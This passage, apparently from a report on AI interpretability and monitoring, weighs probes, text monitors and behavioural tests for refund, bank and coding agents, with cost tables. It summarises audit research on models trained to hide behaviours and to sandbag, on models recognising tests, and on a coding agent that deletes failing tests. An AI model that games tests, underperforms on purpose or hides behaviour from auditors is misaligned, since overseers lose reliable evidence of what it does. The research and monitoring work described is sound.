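| Ember | Finding and steering features | An API key | Moving into Silico | Basic programming | Uncertain future |
| Ellf | Labelling examples | Conversations | Free to $250 per developer per month; enterprise by quote | Basic programming | Labour costs extra |
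| vLLM's own extraction | Saving activations | Weights and control of vLLM | Open source | Running a serving engine | Cannot edit activations |
| vLLM Hook | Live reading and steering | Weights and control of vLLM | Open source | Running a serving engine | No published overhead for the new version |
| vLLM-Lens | Reading and steering | Weights and control of vLLM | Open source | Running a serving engine | About 20% slower in one test |
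| DMI-Lib | Capturing almost any internal value | Weights and control of the engine | Open source | Running a serving engine | Cannot edit activations |
| OrigaMI | Running many detectors at once | Weights and control of vLLM | Research prototype | GPU programming for custom detectors | Not ready for production |
| NNsight | Patching, ablation and steering | Weights | Open source | PyTorch | Too slow for live traffic |
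| NDIF | Experiments on hosted models | A registered key | Free to eligible researchers | PyTorch | Unsuitable for live services |
| TransformerLens | Patching, ablation and steering | Weights of a supported model | Open source | PyTorch | Too slow for live traffic |
| Published feature dictionaries | Suggesting what an activation contains | Weights of the matching model | Free; terms vary | PyTorch | One model and layer each |
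| Neuronpedia | Browsing features and graphs | A web browser | Free to browse | Reading features critically | Selected models only |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs | Weights of a supported model | Open source | Interpretability research | Often gives no clear answer |
| Natural language autoencoders | Written descriptions of activations | Weights of the matching model | Free code | PyTorch | False details |
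| Kiji Inspector | Explaining an agent's choice of tool | Weights and control of vLLM | Apache 2.0 | PyTorch and vLLM | Still changing quickly |

A company can do a lot with the free tools in the table. Using Silico would reduce its engineering work and give it whatever research judgement Goodfire's staff have written into the agents' instructions.

### What a feature dictionary costs

GPU prices vary with the chip, provider and contract length. The calculations below use $3 per GPU-hour, $25 a month to store a terabyte, $150 an hour for a specialist and $40 an hour for customer-service staff, including overheads. These are round numbers for planning, and a company should replace them with its own quotes.

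At the speed of Goodfire's Kimi K2 Thinking pipeline, 14,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs, the computing cost of capturing 3 billion tokens is

$$\frac{3\times 10^9}{14{,}000 \times 3{,}600} \times 8 \times 3 \approx 1{,}430\ \text{dollars}$$

or 476 GPU-hours. Using ten servers doesn't change this figure, since each runs for a tenth of the time. Goodfire finished its capture in one overnight run.

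Storing the 33 TB of activations would cost $825 a month. After two months, the shop would have spent more on storage than on producing the data, which is another reason to delete activations early.

Training the dictionary is cheaper still. If each activation has 7,000 numbers and the dictionary has 56,000 features, the encoder and decoder together have about 784 million weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> in total. A GPU performing 200 trillion useful operations a second would need about 20 hours, which costs $60. Reading the data from disk could slow this down. The first attempt is rarely the best, so the estimate below allows for ten training runs. It also allows for two more captures, perhaps one to correct a poor choice of layer and another after a model update.

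| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First capture | 476 GPU-hours | $1,430 |
| Two more captures | 952 GPU-hours | $2,860 |
| Storage | 33 TB for two months, each capture replacing the last | $1,650 |
| Training | Ten runs of 20 GPU-hours | $600 |
| Naming features | 56,000 at half a cent each, by a language model | $280 |
| Total | | $6,820 |

That is a modest sum for a dictionary of a trillion-parameter model, but it excludes labor. Two weeks of a specialist's time to adapt the serving engine would add $12,000. The shop's own model is far smaller and would probably run faster, but even at the same speed, a single server would capture 50 million tokens in an hour, at a cost of $24.

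### A probe for one year

Suppose the shop already runs its model on two GPUs and handles 10,000 exchanges a day. It wants a probe for refund manipulation that flags 1% of exchanges, and staff will review the 20 highest-scoring flagged exchanges each day.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 50 GPU-hours for training and tests; a 5% slowdown on the live GPUs | $2,778 |
| Labelling | Two people spend a minute each on 3,000 conversations; three months of Ellf at $250 | $4,750 |
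| Specialist time to build it | 160 hours | $24,000 |
| Maintenance | 40 specialist hours for each of two model updates; two hours a week checking alarm rates; four hours a month of staff posing as fraudsters | $29,520 |
| Reviewing alarms | 20 a day at $2 each | $14,600 |
| Total | | $75,648 |

The computing line includes the cost of extra capacity to make up for the slowdown. If the shop's GPUs already have enough spare capacity, computing costs only $150. A second year would cost about $52,000, because the initial building work would already be done.

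The specialist works 344 hours over the year, or about nine weeks, so the shop doesn't need a full-time team. But someone has to be available when the work comes in bursts, after model updates and whenever alarm rates jump. A serving engineer can set up the capture, and a data scientist can fit and test the probe. One person may be able to do both, but the shop would then depend on that person staying. Customer-service staff should do the labelling and reviewing, because they know the refund policy better than the engineer or the data scientist.

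Changing one input at a time shows where the estimate is most fragile:

| Change | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| GPU prices double | $2,778 |
| The shop labels twice as many examples | $4,000 |
| Staff review 40 alarms a day instead of 20 | $14,600 |
| Specialists need twice as many hours | $51,600 |
| Staff review all 100 daily alarms | $58,400 |

Doubling specialist time raises the cost more than doubling any other input, but the number of reviews can far more than double. With ten times the traffic and the same 1% alarm rate, reviewing every alarm would cost $730,000 a year.

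At $60 per fraudulent refund, the probe has to prevent about 1,260 a year, or three and a half a day, to pay for itself. If one exchange in 10,000 is manipulative, the shop sees only one manipulative exchange a day and can't recover the cost. If one in 100 is manipulative, and about 30% of the reviewed alarms are correct, staff would stop six fraudulent refunds a day, worth about $131,000 a year.

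The shop should also price a text monitor before it commits to a probe. If an API charges a tenth of a cent per exchange, monitoring every exchange would cost $3,650 a year, which is the most a probe could save in computing. A probe could save more if customers' messages must stay on the shop's machines, because the shop would then have to host the text monitor itself. A GPU reserved for the monitor all year would cost about $26,000, though a small monitor might share one with other work. The labelling, testing and reviews cost much the same for a probe as for a text monitor.

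### Four weeks on one failure

The second budget covers a failure like the refund agent's, assuming the team finds the cause within four weeks and then fixes it by fine-tuning the model again.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Two GPUs reserved for four weeks; 50 GPU-hours of fine-tuning | $4,182 |
| Labelling and test cases | 60 hours from refund staff | $2,400 |
| Specialist time | An investigator for four weeks and a serving engineer for one | $30,000 |
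| Fixing and retesting | 40 specialist hours | $6,000 |
| Maintenance | Repeating the tests after two later updates, eight hours each | $2,400 |
| Total | | $44,982 |

Renting GPUs only when an experiment is running would save the shop at most $4,000 on its computing bill, while each extra week of the investigator's time costs $6,000.

The largest uncertainty is whether the team finds a cause at all. About $36,600 of the budget goes on the search, and the shop spends it even if the search fails. If half of such investigations succeed, the average cost of each failure explained and fixed is

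$$\frac{36{,}600}{0.5} + 8{,}400 = 81{,}600\ \text{dollars}$$

If one investigation in four succeeds, the rate Anthropic's researchers estimated for attribution graphs, each success costs about $155,000. Nobody has published a success rate for such investigations in companies, so the shop should release the money in stages. Checking the records, the prompt and the tools, and cutting the document down to the phrase that causes the failure, might take three days and cost $3,600. Many failures would need no further investigation. The shop can then decide whether explaining the rest is worth another month.

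A month of Silico adds about 2% to this budget and pays for itself if it saves the investigator seven hours. It could plausibly do that by setting up experiments and running controls overnight, but it could also add work if the agents produce many convincing explanations that the investigator has to disprove. A seven-figure project staffed by Goodfire would cost at least 22 times this budget, so it suits a company whose main product is the model.

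### Depending on a vendor

Goodfire moved on from Ember in under two years, after customers had built on it. Silico's terms offer limited protection against a repeat. Goodfire promises that, during the current term, it won't materially reduce the core functions a customer has bought, but it can change or withdraw a pilot at any time. It provides the platform "as is", doesn't guarantee accurate results, and limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is at most $12,000 for one seat.

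A change of owner at Goodfire is a real possibility. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times as their staff tried to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. A new owner might drop support for competitors' models or stop offering the product to outside customers. The terms bar customers from transferring the agreement without consent but don't restrict Goodfire in the same way, and the licence to use workflow data would continue after the contract ends.

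Probe ownership is the issue most likely to surprise a buyer. Under the terms, Goodfire owns the probes it provides, and the customer must delete all of Goodfire's property when the contract ends. But the customer owns the outputs of its own work on the platform, and a probe that Silico's agents trained on the shop's conversations could arguably fall under either rule. The order form should settle who owns the probe before it goes live. Otherwise, the shop may have to switch off a working probe when the contract ends.

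If a vendor won't disclose a probe's training data, the buyer can't tell whether a good test score came from examples that were also in that data. Published research helps, such as the full paper Goodfire released alongside its reward-hacking probes. But a vendor may train the probe it sells on different examples from the one it describes in a paper, so the buyer still needs to test the product itself.

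Silico's terms neither forbid such testing nor require Goodfire to explain how it trained a probe. A buyer of any vendor's probe should ask for the following in writing:

- A trial on the buyer's own conversations before purchase, with the labels kept from the vendor. Confirming a false positive rate below 1% takes at least 299 harmless conversations.
- The score for every conversation as well as the alarms, so that the buyer can choose its own threshold and measure recall.
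- The sources and dates of the training data, how the vendor labelled them, and whether they include public test sets.
- Notice before the vendor changes the probe, and the option to keep the old version until the new one passes the same tests.
- A copy of the probe that the buyer may keep using after the contract ends.

The last request is technically easy to meet. A linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B takes up only about 16 kB. The shop's engineer could run the probe without the vendor if given its weights, the layer it uses, the rule for combining token scores and the threshold. The shop should also keep its labelled conversations in a plain format on its own machines, because it will need them to train a replacement when the model changes.

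## When to look inside the model and when to test behaviour

Looking inside the model to explain one failure of the refund agent costs about $45,000 and may not succeed. The shop can test the agent on 1,000 invented refund requests in an afternoon, so looking inside makes sense only for questions that behavioural tests can't answer.

Tests measure whether money goes to the wrong customer, which is what the shop cares about. They also cover the whole system. If the order database fails to mark clearance items, a test will show wrong refunds, but a probe on the model may show nothing unusual, because the model is working correctly from a bad record. Tests also work on closed models, and a member of the refund team can write them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI audits, argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because its outputs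 are direct evidence of how it behaves, whatever its internal design.

Tests become less useful as failures become rarer. The formula given earlier for false alarms over many messages also gives the chance that a set of randomly chosen tests includes at least one failure. With 1,000 tests, the shop is almost certain to see a failure that occurs once in 100 conversations. It has a 63% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000, and only a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. The shop would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest of these. This is practical if software can judge the results, for example by checking whether the agent approved a refund on a clearance item. Human reviewers would need 500 hours at one minute per test.

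The formula assumes that the tests resemble real traffic. If nobody at the shop thinks to include the phrase "goodwill resolution", even a million invented requests won't reveal what it does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Replaying real conversations and attachments reduces the guesswork.

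Tests can also mislead when a model recognises them, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this problem among the reasons to keep monitoring a system after release. Replaying real conversations also helps, since they contain fewer signs of a test.

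One wrong output can have several causes. The shop can separate some of them by changing one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the retrieved policy or the order record. Two habits that the model learned in the same round of fine-tuning are harder to separate this way.

### Contests with planted faults

Researchers can compare methods of investigation by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Rao and colleagues quote a description of what appears to be the same game, in which success depended heavily on samples of the training data and the team without them failed. The game supports giving investigators more access, but it doesn't show that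 the teams succeeded because they read activations. A company that fine-tuned its own model already has the fine-tuning data and should search it first.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger comparison from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The team taught each model its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

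An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. The team ran every set-up 16 times on each model. Some of the overall results were as follows:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
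| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the reply's first words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three methods above, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. This and the next two methods need no access to activations, although a closed API may not allow them. The three methods helped only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned all the results. On its own, the agent did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

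The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a provisional next word. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned their behaviour from conversations. After the stricter training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

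Internal tools helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with text completion and in 15 by choosing the reply's first words, using a helper in both cases. This model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work.

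In another case, the agent had useful evidence but didn't use it well. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems in a model that hard-coded test results. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for hard-coding. Honesty steering misled the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better, and an experienced engineer might also do so.

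AuditBench's agent had no failure to start from, and the model it investigated had been trained to hide its behaviour. A company checking a downloaded model it doesn't trust is in much the same position. The shop's engineer, however, has a failed conversation to replay and a model that isn't hiding anything. AuditBench also didn't test activation patching, which needs a known failure. We can therefore learn little from its results about how well internal methods explain the shop's kind of failure.

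Planted faults may be unusually easy to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves the readable traces described earlier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults that develop in other ways could be more diffuse.

### Models built to mislead investigators

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two underperforming models.

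In 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three normal ones. A probe pointed to deception in one underperforming model, but the distracting habits caused false alarms, and the team didn't know which evidence to trust.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin would do on average. At $150 an hour, the whole effort would have cost $36,000. Because the game involved only five models and one team of investigators, it shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often.

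Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Because it sometimes improved normal models too, it was less reliable for detection. But a company that only wants good performance can train on a few correct examples and measure the result, without knowing whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which start holding back without being built to may be harder to correct than these artificial ones.

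### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. If they can only query it, they can't examine its parts separately, so they may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

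An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful reply, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities, or study its internal mechanisms. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, code and deployment records. To keep the weights from leaking, they suggest letting auditors run experiments through a restricted interface or in a secure room.

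The case for access to weights is stronger than the case for interpreting activations. Fine-tuning and searching for harmful prompts both require the weights, but neither requires interpreting activations. An auditor could accept everything Casper and colleagues say about access and still spend the whole budget on these two methods.

Sceptics reply that interpreting a model's internals rarely changes what anyone does. In the refund case, halving the document and searching the training letters would have been enough to find the cause, and the shop needed a rule in its refund tool anyway. The patching experiments confirmed the explanation, but the shop would probably have chosen the same fixes without them. The experiments would have been more useful if the letters had contained nothing unusual.

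Some interpretability researchers have also come to favour practical results over a complete understanding. Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority fits this view. On this view, an explanation is valuable only if it leads to a decision, so a probe that catches fraud can be valuable even if nobody can explain it.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for models that may be hiding something. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the results of output-based audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only for the inputs tested, and only if the model doesn't treat tests differently. AuditBench shows that internal tools sometimes help with such models, but that a good set of prompts usually helps more.

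### What regulators ask for

None of the US guidance described here requires a company to inspect activations. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. For the models it covers, it mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as possible ways to check a design.

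One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since addressed the excluded systems. On 4 November 2026, it published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use generative AI and agents. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements. It suggests stricter controls where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, and where the system acts with little supervision. A simple agent that can make payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

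Examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace an output. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. Saved prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and approvals would provide much of that record. They show the agent's inputs and actions, but not why the model chose one action over another.

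Regulators were already asking banks similar questions in October, according to unnamed sources cited in the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They wanted to know how banks limit and monitor their agents, whether people take part in key decisions, and how a bank would shut an agent down. A bank can answer all of these questions without examining a model's internal activations.

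NIST's report draws on three workshops and 87 papers to survey problems with monitoring across all industries, but it doesn't set rules. In it, Rao and colleagues list poor visibility into models among the gaps, and quote a paper that describes a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to model internals. They also record complaints about the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the lack of trusted standards. The report is not enough to justify buying an activation monitor.

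In some places, a company may have to explain individual decisions. Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and they warn that explanations based only on a model's outputs are often unreliable. But current methods for looking inside a model can't reliably explain every decision either. A lender would be safer making the decision with documented rules or a simple statistical model, and using the language model only to draft the letter to the applicant.

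### A procedure for choosing

The cheapest measures come first, and a company should go on to the next only if a significant risk remains:

1. Fix the prompt, the data and the permissions. Give the model the right documents, and put hard limits on what its tools can do.
2. Test behaviour across the whole system, using real conversations where possible. Repeat the tests after every change.
3. Add a text monitor for failures that are too rare or too varied for tests to find.
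4. Add a probe if the text monitor costs too much at the company's volume or delays replies too long. Keep the text monitor as a second check on what the probe flags.
5. Investigate the model's internals if a serious failure keeps recurring without an explanation, if the possible causes need different fixes, or if the company has to decide whether an untrusted model is safe to use.

The earlier steps also make the later ones easier. A refund tool that rejects clearance items reduces the harm that a monitor has to prevent, and behavioural tests produce labelled examples for training a probe. An investigation needs matched failures and successes, which the tests and monitors will already have collected.

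Some companies should change the order. If a failure could kill people, the text monitor should be in place before launch. A company that has to host its own text monitor may want a probe at a much lower volume.

### What an investigation is worth

The simplest test compares the expected saving with the cost. If an investigation and the resulting fix lower the chance of a repeat from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, a repeat would cost *L*, and the work costs *C*, the net value is

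$$V = (p_0 - p_1)\,L - C$$

Suppose the work costs $60,000 and reduces the chance of a repeat from 10% to 4%. If a repeat would cost $2 million, the expected saving is $120,000 and the work is worthwhile. If a repeat would cost $500,000, the expected saving is only $30,000, which is less than the work costs. The work breaks even if a repeat would cost $1 million.

The 4% estimate has to allow for investigations that find nothing. If 4% is the chance of the $2 million loss after a successful investigation, and only half of investigations succeed, the expected saving drops to $60,000 and the company would only break even.

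The company should also compare the investigation with the next-best fix, not with doing nothing, because many investigations that look worthwhile at first will not be worth their cost on this comparison. Suppose a new rule in the refund tool costs $5,000 and lowers the chance of a $2 million loss from 10% to 5%. The rule reduces the expected loss by $100,000. An investigation that then lowered the chance from 5% to 4% would reduce the expected loss by another $20,000 but cost $60,000.

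Competing causes need a slightly different calculation. Suppose a failure is equally likely to come from a habit the model learned in fine-tuning, which would cost $30,000 to correct, or from a faulty document reader, which would cost $80,000 to replace. Trying the cheaper fix first costs an average of

$$30{,}000 + 0.5 \times 80{,}000 = 70{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

If the company knew the cause, it would spend an average of $55,000. Knowing the cause is therefore worth only $15,000, and the company should just try the cheaper fix.

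That changes if the company can't quickly tell whether the fix worked. If the failure happens about twice a year and doesn't reappear in tests, the company might not realise for months that it had corrected the wrong thing. If there is a 50% chance that it chose the wrong fix, and a wrong fix carries a 10% chance of a $2 million loss during that time, the delay adds $100,000 to the expected cost. Knowing the cause is now worth $115,000, and a $60,000 investigation could pay for itself if it had a good chance of success.

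These probabilities are guesses, so a company should try a range of them. If lowering the initial 10% to 7% changes the answer, the case for an investigation is weak, and the company could begin with a few days of quick checks.

### A bank that hosts its own agent

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model as an agent that reviews payments held on suspicion of fraud and releases those it classifies as legitimate. Greenberg Traurig lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention from examiners. The bank first sets permissions so that the agent can release payments of up to $5,000 and larger ones go to an employee. It then tests the agent on several thousand past cases with known outcomes.

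The agent reviews 20,000 payments a day. A text monitor costs a tenth of a cent per payment, which comes to $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. A probe can't save more than that, so the bank doesn't build one.

Suppose the agent releases 400 linked payments of $5,000 each to a fraud ring in one day, and the bank loses $2 million. With the figures above, a $60,000 investigation looks worthwhile. But the bank can also limit the agent's total daily releases to linked accounts to $500,000, so that a repeat would cost at most a quarter as much. The investigation would then save an expected $30,000, half its cost, so the bank should probably settle for the limit and better tests of linked payments.

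The bank is also considering a newer model from a developer it doesn't trust. The Khaleej Times reports that regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, so the bank may need to justify its choice. It could scan the model for triggers and run an AuditBench-style investigation, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose the bank starts with a 5% suspicion that the model has a hidden behaviour, and that the investigation would find such a behaviour 58% of the time, AuditBench's best overall result. If the investigation finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining probability is

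$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.42}{0.05 \times 0.42 + 0.95} \approx 2.2\%$$

On AuditBench's hardest models, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, the probability that the bank's model has a hidden behaviour would still be 3.9% after it passed the audit. Passing is therefore not a reason for the bank to give the model wider permissions. If the model is only slightly better than one from a trusted developer, using the trusted developer's model is cheaper than trying to rule out hidden behaviour in this one.

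### A retailer that uses a closed model

If the shop had built its assistant on a closed API, it could still limit the refund tool, test the assistant with old conversations and run a text monitor, because none of these steps requires access to activations. They would cover most of its risk, but the shop could not follow the procedure beyond the text monitor.

When a failure recurs without explanation, the shop can still delete parts of the prompt, vary the customer's wording, and run the same conversation on another model. If the second model handles it correctly, switching may be the quickest fix, even though the cause is still unknown. The shop should also send a short example that reproduces the failure to the provider, which can inspect the activations.

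Moving to an open model just to investigate refunds would make little sense. Even 1,000 wrong refunds at $60 each come to $60,000, so lowering the chance of a repeat from 10% to 4% would save $3,600 on average. A closed model is harder to justify when one unexplained error could cost millions. A company facing that risk should consider access to activations before it chooses a model.

### A self-hosted coding agent

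A software company runs an open-weight model on 40 GPUs as a coding agent. The agent reads source files, writes code and runs commands, processing 5 billion tokens a day. The company first keeps it away from live customer systems and requires a developer to approve every change to the main code. It tests the agent on past bugs, using hidden checks so that the agent can't hard-code the answers.

The case for a probe is stronger here. If a text monitor costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading everything would cost $182,500 a year. If a probe read all the traffic and passed 5.5% to the text monitor, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment, the text monitor's bill would fall to about $10,000. Capturing activations slows the GPUs by 5%, which would cost about $53,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, so the company would save roughly $120,000 a year. The probe can also score a dangerous command before the agent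 runs it, without making every command wait for a second model.

The company then notices that the agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The agent may have learned this from old code changes in its fine-tuning data, or the software may be cutting off long error messages, so the agent never sees what went wrong. The company can distinguish between these explanations without reading activations, by running the same 200 tasks with full error messages and with shortened ones. If the agent deletes tests in 8% of tasks with shortened messages and 1% with full ones, most of the problem comes from the software cutting off messages.

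If the rate stays at 8%, the engineer searches the fine-tuning data for changes that deleted tests. Patching is worthwhile if that search also fails and the deletions could let an expensive bug through. The company already has the weights, pairs of similar tasks and a failure it can reproduce, so its engineer can start patching immediately. In the meantime, the company can require a developer's approval before the agent deletes any test.
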